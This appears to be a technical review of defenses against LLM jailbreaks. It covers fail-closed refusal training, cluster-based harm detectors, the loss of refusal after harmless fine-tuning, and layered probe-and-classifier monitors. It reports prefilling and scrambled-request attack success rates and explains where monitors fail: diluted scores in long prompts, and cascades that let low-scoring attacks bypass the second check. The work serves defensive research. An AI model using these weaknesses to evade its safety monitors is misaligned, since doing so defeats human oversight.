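Prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the answer, succeeded against the fail-closed Llama 3 model 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. Zou and colleagues had reported a 3.3% success rate against circuit breakers on the same base model. The two tests differ, but a gap this large probably reflects a real difference between the defenses. The fail-closed model's extra ways of deciding to refuse don't help once an attacker has skipped that decision, whereas circuit breakers act on the model's states while it writes a harmful answer.

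Scrambled requests still succeeded 21.5% of the time against the fail-closed Gemma 2 9B, although latent adversarial training stopped them all. Coalson and Hong also searched the finished Llama 3 model for a new refusal direction. After they removed it, the model gave harmful answers to 17% of requests.

Three of the six jailbreaks were optimised against each defended model, but none was designed to weaken all of a model's refusal signals at once. Coalson and Hong also didn't test circuit breakers, RepBend or the triplet defence, so their results don't show whether redundancy works better than clustering.

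### Splitting the harmful class

A detector can store several harmful clusters instead of one. Qiu and Li trained their text encoder on pairs of inputs with a loss that compares cosine similarities:

loss = log(1 + sum over all *p* and *n* of exp(λ(*s*_n − *s*_p)))

Here *s*_p is the similarity of a pair from the same class, *s*_n is the similarity of a harmful–benign pair, and λ controls how sharply the loss changes with the difference between them. With λ = 20, a same-class similarity of 0.9 and a harmful–benign similarity of 0.6 give a loss of about 0.002. Swapping the two similarities raises it to about 6. Training therefore pushes toward making every same-class pair more similar than every harmful–benign pair.

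They then used *k*-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide each class into 4 to 12 groups, whose centres became the prototypes. If *d*_h and *d*_b are a new input's cosine distances to the nearest harmful and benign prototypes, its harmfulness score is:

exp(−*d*_h/*T*) / (exp(−*d*_h/*T*) + exp(−*d*_b/*T*))

The temperature *T* controls how quickly the score approaches 0 or 1. With *T* = 0.1, distances of 0.2 and 0.5 give a score of 0.95.

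#### Pushing the subclusters apart

This first stage finds subclusters without trying to separate them. In an optional second stage, Qiu and Li trained the encoder to pull each harmful subcluster together and push different ones apart, while keeping harmful inputs away from benign ones. They regrouped the harmful inputs after each of five rounds.

The table shows the effect on new inputs from two familiar datasets. The separation columns give silhouette scores, which compare an input's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

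| Dataset and encoder | Harmful–benign separation | Separation of harmful subclusters | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, first stage | 0.91 | 0.22 | 94.1% | 0.986 |
| WildGuardMix, after five rounds | 0.47 | 0.89 | 91.2% | 0.961 |
| BeaverTails, first stage | 0.80 | 0.12 | 80.5% | 0.877 |
| BeaverTails, after five rounds | 0.45 | 0.72 | 79.3% | 0.833 |

The subclusters became much more distinct, but the detector became worse. The harmful–benign separation score was bound to fall somewhat, because spreading out the harmful class lowers it even if the gap to benign inputs stays the same. But the lower AUC reflects a real loss in detection. The second stage treats harmful prompts from different subclusters as dissimilar, just as it does a harmful and a benign prompt, so the encoder has to balance separating the subclusters against separating harmful prompts from benign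 ones.

On a third dataset, of multi-turn conversations, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 89.3% after five rounds, but much of this gain could come from a better decision threshold. The first-stage detector had flagged every conversation, including all the harmless ones, and the threshold rose from 0.25 to 0.60 over the same rounds.

These results are compatible with the finding that finer labels can make image classifiers harder to fool. Qiu and Li measured accuracy on existing prompts and didn't run new attacks against either version. They also used an algorithm to form the subclusters instead of having people label kinds of harm.

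#### Results on unfamiliar datasets

Qiu and Li also trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, in 12 combinations. For each training dataset, all the detectors in the table used the same encoder.

| Detector | Accuracy | Harmful inputs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 70.3% | 16.7% | 47.3% |
| Linear classifier with distances to harmful clusters | 70.4% | 14.2% | 50.3% |
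| Nearest prototype | 71.9% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

Adding the cluster distances barely changed accuracy. The prototype detector was slightly more accurate overall because it raised fewer false alarms, but it missed more harmful inputs. When Qiu and Li trained it on BeaverTails and tested it on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests, it missed 58.3% of the harmful ones. Several prototypes are not enough to cover unfamiliar attacks. Qiu and Li compared the encoder before and after the second stage only on familiar datasets, so we don't know whether separating the subclusters would help on unfamiliar ones.

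### When the model recognises harm but stops refusing

Clusters can also fail to protect a model if later training breaks the connection between recognising harm and refusing. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on about 10,000 refusals until neither model answered any request in a standard harmful set. They then fine-tuned all of each model's weights on 100 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The attack success rate rose to 59.6% for Llama and 67.5% for Qwen, without any jailbreak.

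General ability also declined, with Llama's MMLU score falling from 63.1% to 47.2% and Qwen's from 73.7% to 68.7%. Refusal was the most fragile ability, but the fine-tuning evidently damaged more than refusal in Llama.

Guo and colleagues argue that the models still represented the requests as harmful and that fine-tuning disrupted the "routing" from this information to a refusal. They offer three kinds of evidence:

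- **Signals inside the model.** They translated the internal states at each layer into the words the model would produce from them. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal words still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliant words grew earlier and became stronger.
- **Swapping internal states.** They copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, at the position where the answer begins. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones.
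- **Quick recovery.** Training on just 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. Starting Llama's answers with an apology, without any training, lowered it from 59.6% to 2.1%.

The swap is weaker evidence than it appears. The final layer's state almost completely determines the next word, so copying it would restore the refusal no matter where in the network the damage occurred. The smaller effect of swaps at earlier layers is more informative. The apology test also has a simple alternative explanation, since a model that has begun to apologise may refuse anything. The strongest evidence is the recovery from 10 examples, which are probably too few to teach a model from scratch what counts as harmful.

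#### Why refusal is so fragile

Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive the models' answers were to small changes in the weights. A few directions in weight space accounted for much of the sensitivity of refusals. After fine-tuning, refusals became 11.2 times as sensitive to changes in one part of the final layer, while answers to science questions became only 1.2 times as sensitive.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how harmless training reaches such directions. Fine-tuning may start almost perpendicular to them, but the curvature of its loss can gradually bend its path towards them. Early on, movement along these directions grows with the square of training time, and damage grows with the square of that movement. Damage therefore grows with at least the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies this lower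 bound by 16.

The proof assumes the path bends in this way, but Springer and colleagues found that measuring the bending in real models would take too much computation. They tested a simpler score for how far fine-tuning had moved two small models along sensitive directions. The score mostly distinguished the datasets that damaged safety from those that didn't when fine-tuning changed all the weights, but not when it used LoRA.

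#### What this means for clusters

If Guo and colleagues are right, a developer could find harmful and benign prompts still separated in a middle layer of a model that no longer refuses. After fine-tuning, the developer therefore has to check the model's answers as well as the clusters. A probe on that layer might still detect the harmful prompts, which is an advantage of a separate detector. But Guo and colleagues measured signals for refusal words, not distances between clusters. In *Q-realign*, the two groups of prompts became harder to tell apart after fine-tuning, so a probe would also need retesting.

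In principle, the triplet defence might be less exposed to this problem because it aims both to trigger a refusal and to remove the details needed for a harmful answer. Fail-closed training might be more exposed if its separate refusal signals all pass through the same final layers. Coalson and Hong tested prompts, prefilled answers and deletions inside the model, but not further training.

### Adding a second check

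Companies that run their own models can combine a probe with a classifier that reads the text. The probe usually runs first because it takes little computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, using roughly a millionth of the computation.

In Anthropic's system, described by Cunningham and colleagues, a probe checks every exchange while Claude is answering. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a fine-tuned smaller Claude model. The system combines their scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The combined system flags 0.05% of traffic, so the second check clears about 99% of what the probe sends it. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system uses about 1% more compute, compared with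 23% more for the company's original system.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by paying people to attack them. A "high-risk" jailbreak had to get answers to more than five of the eight target questions, with at least half the detail that an undefended model would give.

| Design | Relative computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 |
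| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 |

The last design had the lowest rate of successful attacks, but one success is too few to show that it is the most robust. If its true rate were the same as the third design's, testers would still have found at most one high-risk jailbreak about 48% of the time. It is much clearer that the last design costs less.

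#### Different mistakes and more layers

Cunningham and colleagues also tested combinations of detectors on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks. A probe and a text classifier together missed fewer harmful answers than either did alone, and did better than two text classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. This supports combining different kinds of detector over adding more of the same kind. The team used the test data to choose the best weights for combining scores, which inflates the result, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

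Reading more layers helped too. A probe that used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes that used fewer layers did worse. But the attacks were written before the tests, so the results don't show how much harder it would be to design an attack against several layers or detectors at once.

#### A short harmful passage in a long prompt

Using more signals doesn't help if the detector combines them badly. For Google DeepMind's Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues had to combine scores from up to a million tokens. Suppose 10 consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt each score 5 and the rest score −1. The average is −0.94, so a detector that flags positive averages would miss the harmful passage. A detector that averages each run of 10 tokens and takes the highest result would get 5 and flag the prompt.

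Real probes showed the same problem. One that averaged over the whole prompt missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of those hidden in long prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected uses weighted averages over runs of 10 tokens and missed only 3.0% of the attacks in long prompts. Taking the highest score risks false alarms, because a longer harmless prompt has more chances to score high by accident. One probe of this kind flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

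#### What the second check never sees

Kramár and colleagues also paired their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model prompted to act as a classifier. The combined system passes prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only those in between to Flash. Its overall error was slightly lower than that of Flash alone, although the error bars overlap, and it cost about one-fiftieth as much.

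The overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so it can be low even when many attacks are missed. Flash missed 20.7% of the rewritten attacks described in the first section, about half as many as the probe did. Sending all of these prompts to Flash would have caught more of them, but prompts with low enough probe scores never reach it.

How a system combines its checks matters as much as how many it has. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, independently. If either can block a request, the system misses 1% of attacks. If the second detector checks only the requests that the first flags, and the system blocks only those that both flag, it misses 19%. Developers can reduce these misses by setting a low threshold for the first check, as Anthropic does, but they then pay to run the second check on more requests.

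Attackers can also look for prompts that defeat both checks. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and suggest adding measures aimed at users' accounts.
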